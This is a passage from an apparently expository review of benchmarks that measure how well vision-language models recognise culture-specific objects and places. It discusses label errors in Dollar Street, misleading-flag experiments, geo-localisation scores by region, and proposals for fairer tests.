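To test whether texture causes errors, the researchers compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with one trained to rely less on texture. Top-five accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income pictures marked for texture, but only from 32.2% to 33.0% on all pictures. This is consistent with texture causing some of the errors. However, there are at most about 390 such low-income pictures, so the classifier gained no more than 16 of them, and some of that gain could be luck.

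The labels are also a problem, since the annotators disagreed with those of 2,476 pictures, or 18% of the total. Gustafson and colleagues showed these pictures to a second group of raters from several continents. Raters from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, and raters from elsewhere 46.8%. The researchers conclude that regional differences in what words mean are not an important source of variation.

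That seems right, but the same figures suggest that many labels are doubtful to everybody. Raters rejected the label "toilet paper" 88% of the time for the disputed pictures. The grass, leaves and newspaper in this topic were labelled by purpose, like the clay pots labelled "refrigerator", so CLIP's 7.3% for the poorest homes understates how well it recognizes the objects.

### Tourists' photographs

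Crossmodal-3600 may have the opposite weakness, that its pictures differ too little between cultures. Pouget and colleagues suspected this when their models got similar retrieval scores on it, and they blamed photographs taken by tourists.

The captions also affect the scores. The English-only model found the right caption for 50.6% of pictures when the captions were written in English, and for 62.7% when they were translated from other languages. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to the writers, because the non-English captions tend to be more detailed. A difference of 12 points can therefore come from how thoroughly people describe a picture.

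However, the tourist explanation is probably incomplete. The global model's advantage in geo-localisation extended to these same pictures, so they must contain some information about place. Matching captions does not require that information, because a model can match a caption about a parked car without knowing that the car is in Cairo.

### A flag beside the dish

Some tests may be too easy because the pictures contain clues to the answer. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* tests how far models rely on such clues by adding misleading ones. The researchers collected pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. To each picture they added another country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both, such as a Brazilian flag beside Filipino adobo. They then asked models to name the item and its country of origin.

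They added these clues in two ways. In the simpler one, they pasted a flag into the top right corner or a landmark into the bottom left, each at most a fifth of the picture's width and height. In the other, they used an image generator to blend the clues into the scene. They tested 14 model settings, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-VL.

A pasted flag lowered accuracy by up to 18.4%, and a pasted landmark by up to 6.9%. On average, accuracy fell by 8.4% with pasted clues and 17.3% with generated ones. It fell much more for identifying the country than for naming. Less accurate models were more likely to give the added clue's country when they were wrong, so confusion from a cluttered picture does not fully explain the errors.

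Gemini's written reasoning suggests how this happens. In one case, it first described a garment as looking West or Central African, then settled on the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag and began to search for a Congolese name. With landmarks, the reasoning sometimes dismissed the building as unrelated to the object and returned to the object.

The larger drop with generated pictures should be interpreted with some caution, because a generator that adds a flag can also change the dish or garment. The researchers gave a sample of 130 generated pictures an average rating of 4.49 out of 5, but the garments looked the least realistic.

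It can also be reasonable for a model to use a flag, since a flag beside a dish in an ordinary photograph is decent evidence of where the dish comes from. The experiment shows that models will follow such evidence over the look of the object, but not how much their scores on other benchmarks depend on it. To find that out, researchers would have to remove the flags and signs already in those benchmarks' pictures and measure how far accuracy falls.

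### Knowing a place without knowing its culture

Geo-localisation makes these clues part of the task. Pouget and colleagues proposed it as a measure of cultural diversity, and its scores depend strongly on the training data, whereas Crossmodal-3600 retrieval scores did not.

A model can identify a country without knowing anything about how people live there. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,200 Google Street View pictures from 111 cities. The prompt was based on the strategies of people who play a location-guessing game. It directed the models to consider the sun's position, vegetation, number plates, road directions and the language of signs, none of which would help them recognise a culture-specific object such as a bayong.

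On a set of 60 large cities, the models named the right city for 48.8% of pictures from developed cities and 41.7% from developing ones. Accuracy differed more by city size, at 52.4% for cities of over 10 million people and 38.5% for the rest. A city counted as developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires, so the label partly reflects size and fame.

Fame also matters within countries. In another part of the test, Lagos accounted for a tenth of the Nigerian pictures but 43.7% of GPT-4o's answers. The model named the right country for 81% of these pictures and the right city for 22%. Huang and colleagues also found that models tended to place modern urban scenes in rich countries and rural ones in poor countries, so income can affect a country's score in this way too.

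The form of the question can change which regions models appear to do badly on. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models could name the country of pictures from Country211, which has 100 pictures for each of 211 countries. The models answered an open question and two multiple-choice versions, one with random wrong options and one with neighbouring or culturally similar countries as the wrong options. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for six of the 16 regions.

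| Region | Open question | Similar options | Random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| North America | 41.9 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 26.6 | 53.4 | 75.9 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 57.0 | 68.2 |

Models score far lower on Southern Africa than on Western Europe when the question is open, but 16 points higher when they choose among similar options. Southern Africa's neighbours may be easier to tell apart than Western Europe's.

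The models also answered "USA", "India" and "Brazil" too often, and many of the wrong answers for Africa and rural South America were "India". A model that defaults to "India" when uncertain will get many Indian pictures right, so South Asia's lead on the open question partly reflects this default.

Kadiyala and colleagues found that the outsides of buildings and text in the local language helped the models most. Building styles are arguably part of a culture, but reading a sign in Thai requires no knowledge of Thai customs. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can improve at geo-localisation without improving at recognising cultural objects, since more data clearly improved geo-localisation but hardly affected the recognition of household objects. Geo-localisation is therefore a weak measure of cultural knowledge, though it is a good check on whether a training set covers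 the world.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Kadiyala and colleagues defend country labels as a practical proxy for broad cultural differences in large studies. Countries are easy to record and compare, and there is no agreed list of cultures to use instead. They acknowledge that the labels hide differences within countries and leave out multicultural populations and disputed territories. Pouget and colleagues also say they offer no precise definition of cultural diversity and mainly compare countries, regions and income groups.

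The defence works for some purposes. If a product recognises far fewer stoves in Burundi than in Sweden, that is a problem for people in Burundi whatever the cause. The defence works less well when a sample is tiny. All 45 of Dollar Street's Canadian pictures come from one household, so a score for "Canada" on that test reflects only one family's belongings.

In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) examine 35 recent papers on images and culture and argue that benchmarks often reduce culture to naming things in categories such as food, clothing and rituals. CVQA's ten categories, for example, are adapted from a general question-answering test that had nothing to do with culture. For a picture of a Filipino rice cake, CVQA's questions cover the food's name and when people usually sell it, but not who makes it, whether it has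 religious significance, or whether people make it at home or buy it on the street.

Drawing on cultural studies and semiotics, the study of signs, they propose five changes:

- People from a culture should help decide what a test asks and judge the answers.
- Tests should cover how people make and use an object, and who uses it.
- They should cover symbolic meaning. A circle made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey and Brazil.
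- They should allow for viewers who understand the same picture differently.
- They should treat meanings as changing over time, for example by using advertisements from different decades.

The criticism is fair for most of the tests covered so far, but the Seeing Culture Benchmark describes artefacts by their meaning, and *NormViz* tests whether models can judge if behaviour is appropriate in a particular country. Yadav and colleagues also did not test any of their proposals, and some would be hard to score. If viewers from one culture disagree about what a picture means, a benchmark needs a way to accept several answers.

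Naming is also more useful than they allow. Retrieval and grounding both start from a word, and a model that cannot connect "bayong" to the right bag will find the wrong object for a user, even if it can write well about Philippine markets. Naming is a reasonable minimum to test, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of cultural understanding.

### What a better test would need

A better test would have to separate culture from income and photography. Researchers could commission pictures from homes with similar incomes in each country, with the same instructions about lighting and distance. This need not be expensive, since GeoDE's pictures cost about a dollar each. Local people would choose the concepts and check the labels, for example by deciding whether a newspaper should count as toilet paper.

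In a grounding test, every picture should contain an ordinary object for comparison. Suppose a model correctly boxes 80% of the plastic buckets in Philippine market scenes and 82% in Canadian ones, but only 40% of the bayongs, a type of woven bag. If the bayongs are about as large and visible as the buckets, poor lighting or errors in how the model writes coordinates cannot explain most of the 40-point difference. Researchers could then ask the model to find the "woven bag" in the same scenes. If accuracy rose to 75%, the model could locate most of the bags but often failed to connect them with the word "bayong".

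A retrieval collection should contain equal numbers of pictures from each country and income level, and the results should appear next to the chance level. Local judges could mark which pictures are distinctive of their region. Testing a model again with flags and writing in the pictures covered up would show how much it depends on them.

People from inside and outside the culture should take the test too. If outsiders do as well as insiders, the test probably requires little cultural knowledge. If insiders also fail, the pictures or labels are probably flawed.
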